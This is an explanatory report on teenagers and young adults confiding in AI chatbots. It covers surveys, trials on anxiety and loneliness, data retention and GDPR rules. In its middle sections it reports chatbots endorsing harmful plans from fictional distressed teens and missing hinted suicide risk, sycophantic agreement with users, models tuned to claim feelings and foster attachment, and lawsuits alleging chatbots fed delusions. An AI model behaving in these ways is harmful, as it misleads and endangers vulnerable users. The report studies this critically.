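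Better records by age could help answer this question. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) tracks ChatGPT messages from individual accounts up to September 2026, including how topics vary by users' stated age. But because it counts messages, it can't show how many young people have ever confided in the chatbot.

### Distress and other sources of help

Other researchers also find that people who are struggling use chatbots more for personal matters. In the OxWell survey, pupils with more symptoms of depression and anxiety were more likely to have used AI for support, even after Okechukwu and colleagues adjusted for nine other characteristics, such as gender, ethnicity and bullying. The odds rose by 46% for each standard deviation on the symptom scale, roughly the gap between an average pupil and one with more symptoms than five in six others. They were 39% higher among pupils who had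 ever harmed themselves and 58% higher among those who often felt lonely.

The Independent's *Staggering number of teens using chatbots for mental health support* reports Youth Endowment Fund figures on teenagers affected by serious violence. It says 38% of victims and 44% of perpetrators had used chatbots for support, compared with 25% of teenagers overall. A University of Bath study similarly found that students with the lowest well-being were more likely to rely on chatbots, according to Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026).

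The questions themselves create some of this link, as they do in the French survey. Gallup's result is stronger evidence because its question about using AI as a companion didn't depend on being in distress, and people who used AI this way still reported more loneliness.

In France, Hoibian found that people with an emotional relationship with AI meet friends and family more often than average, yet 40% of them always or often feel lonely, compared with 18% of everyone else. EenVandaag, by contrast, found that young Dutch people with few or no friends were more likely to discuss personal matters with a chatbot. The French group extends well beyond the young and includes many Parisians and professionals, which may be why its members socialise more.

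Chatbot users don't generally seem to be avoiding other help. Of the 662 OxWell pupils who had used AI for support, all but 52 (92%) had also turned to someone or something else, and 46% had used formal services such as health or social care. But the survey's framing makes these shares hard to apply to other young people. Pupils who count a chatbot as mental health support were probably already looking for support, and many who ask it about a bad day would not have reported doing so.

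The overlap with professional care was smaller in RAND's survey, whose questions used everyday words for feelings. Among young Americans who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months, 27.7% had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with about 17% of the others. The second group is much larger, so roughly seven in ten of those who had asked a chatbot had not recently discussed their mental health with a physician. Of everyone who had asked a chatbot, 63% had told nobody about it, and 16% had told a parent, teacher, doctor or other trusted adult. Most of those who had told someone had told a friend.

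## Does confiding in a chatbot help or harm?

In a large recent trial, an app built for therapy reduced anxiety and depression in adults. General-purpose chatbots seem to have at most small effects on adults' loneliness, and hardly any research can show how confiding in one affects people under 18. In tests with simulated users, many chatbots overlooked distress, especially when the user mentioned it in passing.

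### Three explanations for the link with anxiety

French respondents who screen positive for anxiety are much more likely than the others to use AI for personal matters. Anxiety may lead young people to chatbots, chatbots may make them more anxious, or something else, such as isolation, may cause both. Each explanation would produce the same gap, and respondents answered the survey only once, so the results can't distinguish between them.

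The three explanations for the link between anxiety and confiding in a chatbot lead to different predictions. If anxiety leads to use, an anxious 15-year-old should confide more a year from now than a calm classmate who confides equally often today. If use worsens anxiety, a teenager who confides a lot should later be more anxious than a classmate who is equally anxious today but doesn't confide in a chatbot. Researchers can check both predictions by questioning the same people several times. If isolation causes both, the link should mostly disappear when researchers compare young people who are equally isolated, and giving up the chatbot should leave anxiety unchanged.

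Following people over time doesn't fully rule out a hidden cause. Bullying could make a teenager anxious in March and send them to a chatbot in May, and it would look as though the anxiety had led to the use. Random assignment deals with this problem. If a coin toss decides who uses a chatbot, bullied and isolated people will be split about evenly between the groups. Any later difference between the groups must then come from the chatbot or from chance, provided that few people drop out.

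All three explanations could be partly true, and the mix could vary from one teenager to another.

### Studies that follow people over time

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reports that most research on adolescents and AI consists of one-off surveys. The review describes one study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Those with more anxiety and depression were more likely to become dependent on AI later, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. Their wish to escape their feelings and connect with someone accounted for the link between distress and later dependence.

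That supports the first explanation, but it is only one study, and dependence is much narrower than asking a chatbot for advice. Not finding an effect in the other direction also doesn't prove there is none.

Why people use AI seems to matter as well. Nagata and colleagues cite a survey in which young adults who used AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning had less. A survey of 20,847 American adults, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, found 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression among people who used AI daily for any purpose. Like the French survey, both measured use and mood at the same time, so they can't show which came first.

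*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower well-being about a year later, apparently because users had less contact with people. The researchers started with 1,182 users of Character.AI, but only 439 answered the second survey. They corrected for the dropouts statistically, which works only if they modelled the reasons for leaving correctly. For example, if users who had found a partner lost interest in the survey and dropped out, companionship could look more harmful than it is.

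### Trials of chatbots built for therapy

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from Mexico. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a trial of 1,964 distressed women aged 18 to 50. A random half got free access to Mindsurf, an app with an AI chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy, and the other half had to wait six months. This therapy teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and return to activities that improve their mood.

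Over those six months, mental health was 0.29 standard deviations better in the group with the app. The average woman with access did better than about 61% of those without it, compared with 50% if the app had no effect. The effect on anxiety alone was smaller, about 0.20 standard deviations. On the GAD-7, the test Ipsos BVA used, 34% of women with access scored 10 or more, compared with 43% of those without. Severe anxiety and severe depression also became slightly less common, which is some reassurance that the app wasn't making a vulnerable minority worse.

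The women didn't become dependent on the app either. They used it for about four hours in total, and fewer than 10% were still using it after six months, but most of the benefit lasted. Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned habits early, such as better sleep routines, and kept them up.

The trial can't show how much of this came from the chatbot, because the app also included a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments. The women in the control group knew they were waiting for the app, which may have affected how they felt. Mindsurf is also very different from ChatGPT. The company behind it restricts the chatbot to mental health, has professionals review some conversations, and runs a separate system to detect acute distress.

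Other trials are smaller. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial of the American university's chatbot, Therabot, with 106 people who had depression, generalised anxiety disorder or an eating disorder, and reports significant improvements in their symptoms. Kuta et al. (2026) compared a therapy chatbot with a general one in a pilot trial. The therapy chatbot's users did slightly better on depression and anxiety, but the differences could easily have been chance, and the pilot was too small to show that a general chatbot works equally well.

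### Trials of general-purpose chatbots and companions

Researchers have mostly tested other chatbots for their effects on loneliness and attachment, and not on anxiety. Four of the main trials approached the question differently:

- Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants.
- Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, assigned people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT.
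- The University of British Columbia compared a supportive chatbot with a human stranger, as described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).
- *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games.

The percentages for the Canadian trial come from 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, and the result for the companion chatbot comes from *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

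| Trial | Who took part | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users in the US | 2 weeks | 14 days without AI, or 1 day | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower after 14 days without AI |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, average age 40 | 4 weeks | Personal conversations, or any topic | Personal group very slightly lonelier, but less dependent on AI |
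| UBC | 296 first-semester students | 2 weeks | Chatbot, unknown fellow student, or one-sentence diary | Loneliness down about 2% with the chatbot, 9% with the student, 2% with the diary |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 people | 3 weeks | Companion chatbot, or word games | No overall difference in loneliness or relationships |

None of these trials involved schoolchildren. The Canadian students are the closest to the survey's age group. Their result is more encouraging about people than discouraging about chatbots. The chatbot did them no apparent harm, and they were in a better mood after talking to it than after writing in the diary, but it reduced loneliness no more than the diary did.

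Shorter studies may look more positive because a chatbot can make someone feel less lonely for the evening without changing how lonely they are two weeks later. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness scores fell by about 7.6 points, from an average of 36.6, during a daily chat.

Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence that general-purpose AI can make people lonelier, but the effect is small. The average person who gave up AI for two weeks ended up less lonely than about 54% of the comparison group. The researchers planned the sample to detect an effect three times that size, so a repeat of the trial could well find no effect. People knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI earned an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for the others. More people also dropped out of the comparison group (26%) than the group that gave up AI (14%). Still, the difference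 in loneliness was at least as large two weeks after the trial ended.

Giving up AI had no clear effect on participants' emotional state or wider well-being. The trial also provides little evidence about confiding, since only 3.2% of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Any effect probably came mainly from everyday uses, such as asking ChatGPT for a recipe instead of asking a relative.

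Fang and colleagues are often cited for a different result, that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk beyond a five-minute minimum, so this result has the same three possible explanations as the French survey's findings. All the participants used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

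### Can clinicians tell AI advice from expert advice?

The quality of a chatbot's answers is a separate question from how it affects people over time. Ludwig Franke Föyen, a psychologist at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, told Reuters when the survey came out that even licensed professionals may struggle to tell AI advice from a human expert's. He was referring to the study *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025).

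The researchers took readers' letters about relationships and mental health from an advice column in the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter, along with the experts' published replies. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 model 20 columns as examples and had it answer six other letters. Then 43 licensed clinicians, nearly all psychologists, rated the experts' and GPT-4's answers to those six letters without being told who wrote them, and guessed the author of each.

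Participants guessed correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance. They also rated the AI answers at least as highly as the others.

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | AI | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 |
| Understanding the person's perspective | 3.67 | 3.39 |
| Sharing the person's feelings | 3.45 | 3.05 |
| Wanting to help | 3.66 | 3.27 |

Only the last two differences are larger than chance would readily explain. The clinicians gave much higher ratings to answers they believed an expert had written, which Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret as a bias in favour of experts. But nobody told the clinicians who had written the answers, so they may instead have assumed that an expert wrote the ones they thought were good.

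The study is fairly strong evidence that AI can write good advice under favourable conditions. The letters were clear and long, typically about 340 words, and the AI only had to answer once. A teenager may instead type one vague line and continue for an hour. The researchers also removed signs of AI writing such as bullet points, recruited fewer clinicians than planned, and used only six letters. One columnist wrote most of the expert replies. Nobody measured whether the advice helped the people who had asked for it.

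### How chatbots respond to distress

To respond well in a crisis, a chatbot first has to detect that something is wrong. Researchers test this by writing to chatbots as fictional users.

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* covers how 25 popular chatbots responded to adolescents with urgent health problems. According to HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots*, the researchers rated 62.7% of responses empathetic but only 46.7% appropriate, so some empathetic responses were not appropriate. All the general-purpose chatbots had a policy on self-harm, but fewer than half of the companion chatbots did.

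*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* tested ten therapy and companion chatbots with fictional troubled teenagers who proposed harmful plans. The chatbots endorsed almost a third of the proposals. The two companion chatbots endorsed 58%, compared with 25% for the eight therapy chatbots. All ten reacted at once to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three missed it when a depressed girl hinted at it.

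The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that newer chatbots respond better to explicit statements of this kind. It also describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 44% of a chatbot's responses to a fictional 13-year-old contained harmful content.

In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) wrote a long, ordinary conversation about meals and messages to friends, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. No single sign amounted to a crisis, but together they were worrying. The user mentioned all five in one message in some versions and spread them over the conversation in others. Three mental health support workers decided in advance what a good response would be, from gently suggesting support to stopping the task.

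| Share of conversations that met the support workers' standard | All signs in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

The signs were the same in both versions, so the results differed because of how the user revealed them. A student who asks for help with an essay and, over the course of an hour, mentions not sleeping or eating would be in the right-hand column. This helps explain why companies report much better results in their own tests. Peart and colleagues note that OpenAI reported 93% compliance with its rules on delusion, psychosis and mania for GPT-5, up from 27% for an earlier model.

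These percentages depend on who sets the standard. In a study that Peart and colleagues cite, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some put safety first and others cared more about keeping the person talking. The user's messages were also scripted, so they never changed in response to the chatbot. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) uses a more realistic method. An AI model plays a teenager in scenarios that clinicians wrote, and its replies depend on what the chatbot says.

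The companies also dispute some of the criticism. After Common Sense Media tested chatbots with teenagers' accounts in 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Education Week (2025) that the assessment didn't reflect all of the company's safeguards, such as crisis hotlines and alerts to parents.

### Too much agreement

One suggested cause of harm is that chatbots agree with their users too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like answers that take their side. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

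Two of the uses in the survey concern quarrels and problems with other people, and a chatbot gets only one side of an argument. Nagata and colleagues describe experiments in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people more certain that they were right and less willing to accept responsibility for a conflict.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to discuss personal matters for three weeks with a chatbot that took their side, stayed neutral or challenged them, or to use no chatbot. Those with the agreeable chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, but they spent just as much time with other people.

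The likely reason is that participants compared the chatbot with the people in their lives. Those with the agreeable chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by those people. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of participants chose to continue with the agreeable chatbot after trying all three kinds, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

The difference in satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues classed that measure as exploratory. They also found no sign that one conversation with an agreeable chatbot made people blame the other person more, which fits poorly with the earlier experiments. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research suggesting that people don't accept everything an AI tells them: few participants followed its moral advice when the AI gave bad reasons.

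A chatbot that agrees too much could be much more dangerous for a small group of people, because it might strengthen paranoid ideas by going along with them. Nagata and colleagues review reports of people whose delusions began or grew worse during intense chatbot use. In a survey of 1,003 young adults, those at higher risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI intensively. But the evidence so far is mainly individual cases and one-off surveys.

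### Design for engagement

On the second suggested cause, Franke Föyen warned Reuters that general-purpose chatbots are built for engagement and that companies' goals may not match the needs of mental health care. A company that earns more when people keep talking to its chatbot has little reason to make the chatbot suggest talking to a friend instead.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal workings of one of Meta's Llama models to make it more or less friendly. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in a relationship, while the colder ones were impersonal. They then assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

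At first, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Although people enjoyed the friendly versions less over time, they were about 6 points sadder to end conversations with them than with the cold ones, and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of conversations brought no detectable benefit to their mental or social health, and they found the friendly versions no more helpful.

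This is good evidence that friendly design increases attachment, although 6 points is far short of addiction. It doesn't show that companies intend this effect. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. Companies could cause this trend without planning to hook users, if they train their models on what people like in short conversations.

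Other results count against describing chatbots as addictive in general. In the trial that compared a companion chatbot with word games, people were more likely to keep playing the games afterwards than to keep using the chatbot. After a week, the adults in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged only 1.45 on a scale of emotional dependence from 1 to 5. Teenagers might react more strongly, but these trials can't show whether they do.

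### Availability, cost and a first step towards care

One argument for confiding in a chatbot is that other help is hard to get. Peart and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1.7 million people in England were waiting for mental health care in 2025. They also cite a survey in which 42% of patients said they had got worse during the wait. A chatbot is available during that wait, including at night.

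It is also cheap. Angelucci and colleagues put the cost of the Mexican therapy app at about $1 per user per month. Some people may find it easier to be honest with a machine. In an experiment that Peart and colleagues describe, people who believed a virtual interviewer was fully automated were less afraid to reveal things about themselves than people who thought a human was involved. A chatbot could therefore be a useful place to practise saying something difficult for the first time.

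Users report both benefit and harm. In a survey of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, also cited by Peart and colleagues, 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health or well-being. Two thirds of those users found it beneficial, and 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. But 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The 20% and the 9% are both large enough to take seriously, but neither is a reliable count of chatbots' effects, because users can't know what would have happened without the chatbot.

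### Do chatbots replace other people?

The best evidence suggests that using a chatbot supplements professional care rather than replaces it. In the Mexican trial, access to the app raised the share of women who had seen a therapist in the past month by about 5 percentage points, or 35%, which implies a rise from roughly 15% to 20%. The increase came mainly from the more distressed women. Only four women used the app's own service for finding outside help, so the app probably worked by making therapy seem more useful or more manageable. The result may not apply to ChatGPT, or to teenagers who can't arrange therapy for themselves.

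The American survey by McBain and colleagues seems consistent with this, since young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician were more likely than others to ask a chatbot for advice. But people in greater distress are more likely to seek every kind of help, so this correlation could appear even if chatbots put some of them off seeing a doctor.

AI seems to replace everyday human company to a limited extent, at least among adults who use ChatGPT mainly to get things done. When people in the trial by Zhao and colleagues gave up AI, they met others in person more often and felt better supported, without working any less. About 8% of them wrote that they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42% had noticed little or no change in their social lives.

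A chatbot may also make people feel less need to discuss a problem with someone close to them, even if they spend just as much time together. In one experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to discuss a personal problem with a chatbot and then imagine having the same conversation with someone close to them. Those who had talked to an agreeable chatbot were more likely to feel they had already discussed the problem enough, and they expected that making the other person understand would take more effort.

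Franke Föyen told Reuters that it is a concern if someone turns to a chatbot instead of a parent, friend or professional. The Canadian trial suggests that such a person might miss the chance to support someone else. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the students did, but the students who talked to each other could also give support, and the UBC researchers think this may be what made them less lonely.

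### The lawsuits

Several families have sued over what they describe as the worst outcomes. A complaint gives one side's account of a single case, so it can't show how often chatbots cause harm, but it can reveal failures that an experiment with a few hundred volunteers would miss.

In August 2025, a Californian couple sued OpenAI for the wrongful death of their 16-year-old child, according to Peart and colleagues. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. A settlement ends a case without a ruling on whether the allegations are true.

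Reuters mentioned another case in its story on the survey. The family of a Florida man sued Google earlier in 2026, alleging that its chatbot Gemini contributed to his paranoia and suicide. The story included no reply from Google.

In other American lawsuits against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, plaintiffs similarly allege that chatbots fed users' delusions, encouraged emotional dependence or contributed to several deaths, according to Peart and colleagues. As of 2025, US courts had largely not settled whether a developer is liable for what its chatbot writes. In one case against Character.AI, a judge declined to rule that the US constitution's guarantee of free speech covered the chatbot's output.

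## What happens to what young people tell a chatbot?

When a teenager tells ChatGPT about panic attacks, OpenAI keeps the conversation until the user deletes it. Under the standard settings, OpenAI may also use the conversation to train its models, and its staff or contractors may read it in some cases. Only 32% of young people in France say they know what happens to the information they give to AI. European law gives health data special protection, but Italy's two fines against chatbot companies were for other failings, and a court has annulled the larger one.

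### What respondents know, and what they think they know

Ipsos BVA asked respondents whether they know what happens to the information people give to AI tools. In France 32% said yes, compared with 37% in Sweden and 46% in both Germany and Ireland. The gap with Germany and Ireland is far too large to be chance, while the gap with Sweden only just exceeds its margin of error. Only 7% of French respondents answered "yes, completely", and another 25% chose a weaker yes.

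In their infographic, Groupe VYV and CNIL present the 32% as the share of French people who consider themselves well informed. That is confusing, because 60% told Ipsos BVA they were well informed about the risks of using AI.

| French respondents | Feel well informed about the risks of AI | Say they know what becomes of the information |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 32% |
| Personal users | 70% | 44% |
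| Everyone else | 51% | about 21% |
| Aged 11–12 | 54% | 20% |
| Aged 23–25 | 64% | 41% |

(The 21% doesn't appear in the slides, but it follows from the two figures above it.)

Personal users are more confident on both questions. Of the 475, 70% feel well informed about the risks, but only 44% say they know what happens to their information. At least 26%, or more than 120 people, therefore feel informed without claiming to know what happens to their information. Some of them may have been thinking of other risks, such as bad advice.

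Neither question tests knowledge. A 14-year-old who believes that a chat vanishes when the window closes could honestly say yes to both. Personal users may know more because they have spent more time with the settings, or they may confide in AI because they already feel sure it is safe. The published results include no factual question, such as whether a company's employees can read chats, so they don't show how many of the 44% are right. The gap between boys (38%) and girls (26%) could also reflect confidence as easily as knowledge.

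Ipsos BVA also asked whether people can trust AI with what they tell it about their personal lives.

| Can people trust AI to… | Yes, totally | Yes, partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep what they say secret | 22% | 34% | 44% |
| make sure that nobody uses what they say | 17% | 34% | 49% |

In the survey, 56% trust AI at least partly to keep a secret, and 51% trust it at least partly to prevent any use of what they say. Groupe VYV and CNIL stress that 80% of young people don't fully trust AI, which is correct but combines those who trust it partly with those who don't trust it at all. The wording of the question is also a little odd, because the company behind a chatbot, not the chatbot itself, decides who reads or uses a conversation. ChatGPT's standard settings don't prevent all use of what people tell it.

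Among French respondents, 75% would like more information about what AI does with what people tell it, and 73% want to know what they should avoid telling it. 85% want to know more about at least one of the four subjects listed. Saying yes in a survey takes little effort, so these figures don't show how many would read an explanation.

### One message, step by step

Suppose a 16-year-old in Lyon with a free ChatGPT account writes that they have had panic attacks since their parents separated.

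OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is legally responsible for the data of users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company collects the message along with the user's IP address, device and approximate location. The account also contains a name and date of birth. OpenAI processes all this on servers outside Europe, including in the United States. The chat, even if archived, stays in the account until the user deletes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

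Depending on the settings, ChatGPT can save details as "memories" and draw on earlier chats. If a teenager mentions panic attacks, they could therefore come up again weeks later, when the teenager asks for help with a revision timetable. OpenAI lists deleting a chat and deleting a memory as separate actions, so someone who wants to remove every trace may need to do both.

OpenAI may use a user's messages and the chatbot's replies to train its models unless the user opts out. Opting out may not cover everything, because the privacy policy also allows OpenAI to use content when someone gives feedback. A teenager who rates a reply as helpful could therefore be letting OpenAI use the conversation, even after opting out.

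OpenAI's help page on consumer data lists four reasons authorised staff and contractors may look at what users write: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters and to improve the models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these. The company restricts and logs this access, but it also asks people not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used", which for many people includes a message about panic attacks.

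**Safety monitoring.** OpenAI monitors users' messages for illegal activity and misuse of its services. It may also give information to the authorities or other third parties if the law requires it or the company believes this will protect someone's safety. The company is unlikely to pass on an ordinary message about panic attacks, but it might pass on a threat to hurt someone.

**Advertising.** In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would bring ads to 31 European countries, including all four in the survey, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries*. Only users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan see them. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company doesn't give advertisers access to chats, and it shows no ads near conversations about mental health or to accounts it identifies as belonging to someone under 18.

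The 16-year-old should therefore see no ads, but slightly more than half of the survey's French personal users are probably 19 or older. For them, the protection depends on software recognising that a conversation is about mental health, which is harder when someone writes only that they can't sleep. Ads in Europe can reflect the subject of the current chat but not earlier ones, because OpenAI isn't offering personalised ads there at first. However, it has already written rules for personalised ads, under which it would use past chats to choose ads if the user consents.

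A deleted chat disappears from the user's account at once, and OpenAI aims to erase it from its systems within 30 days. It makes exceptions for security and legal reasons, and for chats it has already "de-identified" for training and separated from the account. OpenAI says it won't try to re-identify people from these chats. But a chat about someone's family can itself contain names and places, so its privacy depends on how thoroughly OpenAI removes them.

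The main controls each stop only part of this.

| What the user does | What it stops | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Opts out of training | Use of chats to improve models, except through feedback | Storage, memory, and staff reading chats for the other three reasons |
| Uses a temporary chat | Saving to history, new memories and training | OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety |
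| Deletes a chat | Storage, usually within 30 days | De-identified copies, separately saved files and data needed for security or legal reasons remain |

Google's rules for Gemini have differed most on deletion. Google (2025) said in its March 2025 privacy notice that it kept conversations seen by human reviewers for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted them. A message sent at 16 could remain until the sender was 19. Even with the activity setting off, Google kept chats for 72 hours. Terms.Law (2026), which publishes automated assessments of companies' terms, gave the same two periods in June 2026 and reported that Google didn't use Gemini chats to show ads. Google last updated its notice in October 2026.

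### What is different for minors?

OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use its services, and users under 18 need a parent's permission. Yet two thirds of the French 11- and 12-year-olds in the survey use AI tools, and 35% use them for personal matters. Any who have their own ChatGPT accounts are breaking OpenAI's rules, though some may use other companies' chatbots or a parent's account. A child who gives a false date of birth may miss the protections meant for minors.

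To catch such cases, OpenAI estimates users' ages, partly from when they use ChatGPT, how long they have had an account and the general topics they discuss. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI began rolling this out worldwide on 18 August 2026. To protect young people, the company therefore has to analyse how they use the chatbot, including what they talk about.

Parents and teenagers can also link their accounts, which gives parents control over some settings. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the setting that lets OpenAI use a teenager's conversations to improve its models is on by default. Parents who link accounts to protect their child's privacy have to turn that setting off.

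Linking also means that other people may learn about some of the teenager's messages. OpenAI may alert a parent if its systems and trained reviewers see signs of a serious risk of self-harm. The panic attacks alone probably wouldn't lead to an alert, but a message about wanting to die could, and a reviewer would see some of the activity first. There is a good case for alerting a parent when a life may be at risk, but 35% of the French personal users turn to AI partly to talk about things they tell no one, and some of them might write less if they knew about the alerts. Others may not link their accounts, since linking is voluntary, and OpenAI lets users unlink them at any time.

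### Which legal rules apply to the message?

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. Article 6 lists six, and OpenAI relies on different ones for different steps.

| Use of the message | Legal basis OpenAI gives |
|---|---|
| Replying to it | Contract with the user |
| Training models | Legitimate interests |
| Preventing abuse | Legal obligation or legitimate interests |
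| Alerting a parent to a serious danger | Vital interests, meaning protection of someone's life |
| Showing ads that aren't personalised | Legitimate interests |
| Personalising ads | Consent |

"Legitimate interests" allows a company to use data without asking first if the use is necessary for a genuine purpose and the person's interests don't outweigh that purpose. The GDPR requires particular care in weighing the two when the person is a child. People also have the right to object, which is why a way to opt out of training matters.

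Health data has extra protection. Article 9 prohibits using data about a person's physical or mental health unless one of ten exceptions applies. Explicit consent is one, but a contract and legitimate interests are not. A company that wants to train a model on messages about panic attacks therefore needs both a basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9.

OpenAI's privacy policy has no separate entry for health data. This doesn't prove that the company breaks the law, because it may ask for consent at some other point or rely on an exception the policy doesn't name. OpenAI could argue that people who describe their panic attacks to a chatbot have chosen to share that information. That is a reasonable argument for using the message to write a reply, but a much weaker one for using it in training, because someone who asks for help hasn't explicitly agreed to let a company use their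 words to improve a product.

It can also be hard to tell which messages count as health data. "I was diagnosed with anxiety" clearly does, while "school was awful today" probably doesn't. Many messages fall in between, and a long series of them may show more about a person's health than any single message. Belgium's data protection authority warns in *L'impact de l'intelligence artificielle sur la vie privée* (2026), a guide for the public, that AI systems can infer someone's health or emotional state from indirect signs such as browsing history or tone of voice, often without the person knowing. These inferences can also be wrong.

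### At what age can a child consent?

Article 8 of the GDPR sets the age at which children can consent on their own to an online service's use of their data. The standard age is 16, but each country can set it as low as 13. Germany and Ireland have kept 16, France has chosen 15 and Sweden 13. For children below their country's age, a parent has to consent, and in France both the child and the parent must consent.

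These ages apply only when a company relies on consent, which limits their effect on chatbots. OpenAI relies on a contract to answer messages and on legitimate interests to train its models, so Article 8 doesn't cover either. Whether a 14-year-old can make a valid contract depends on each country's contract law, but OpenAI's age rules are the same in all four countries.

The differences would matter more if companies had to ask for consent before using what teenagers write about their health. A 14-year-old in Sweden could agree alone, while one in France, Germany or Ireland would need a parent's permission. Many teenagers would find that awkward, because they would have to tell a parent that they use a chatbot before confiding in it about something they want to keep from their parents.

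### How does this compare with seeing a psychologist?

Nearly half (46%) of the French personal users sometimes regard AI as a psychologist, but conversations with it don't have the same legal protection. Article 226-13 of the French penal code makes it a crime to disclose a secret learned through one's profession, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of €15,000. Section 203 of the German criminal code is similar and explicitly covers psychologists. These duties have exceptions, such as allowing professionals in France to report the abuse of a child.

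Like psychologists, OpenAI's contractors have to keep what they read confidential, but they owe that duty to the company. OpenAI decides, within the law, why people may read chats and what else it does with them. It can change that policy, whereas a psychologist's duty of confidentiality is set by the penal code, which the psychologist can't change.

The GDPR reflects this difference. One exception in Article 9 allows the use of health data for diagnosis and treatment if someone with a legal duty of secrecy is responsible for it. That covers a psychologist's notes, but it would be hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which isn't a treatment and has no clinician in charge.

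Still, a chatbot may feel more private to a teenager. Seeing a psychologist usually means that a parent arranges or pays for the appointments, and the psychologist may want to involve the family. A parent may never learn that their child talks to ChatGPT. If respondents were thinking of their parents and classmates when they said they trust AI to keep a secret, their answer is more reasonable, because those people are unlikely to find out, even though a stranger at a technology company might read the chat.

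### What have regulators enforced?

The clearest European case involving a chatbot people confide in is that of Replika, an AI companion that users can treat as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. According to Garante privacy's *AI*, a press release of May 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the app's American owner, Luka, €5 million. It found that in February 2023, when it blocked the app in Italy, Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data and had an inadequate privacy policy. Luka said that minors couldn't use Replika but had no way of checking users' ages, and the checks it added later were flawed. The authority ordered Luka to comply with the GDPR and opened a second investigation into how it trained its model. An appeal against the fine was pending at the time of the press release.

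Even in this case, Luka wasn't found to have broken Article 9, which contains the special rules for health data. EDPB's *AI*, a summary from the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, lists breaches of the rules on lawfulness, transparency, collecting no more data than necessary and building in protection from the start.

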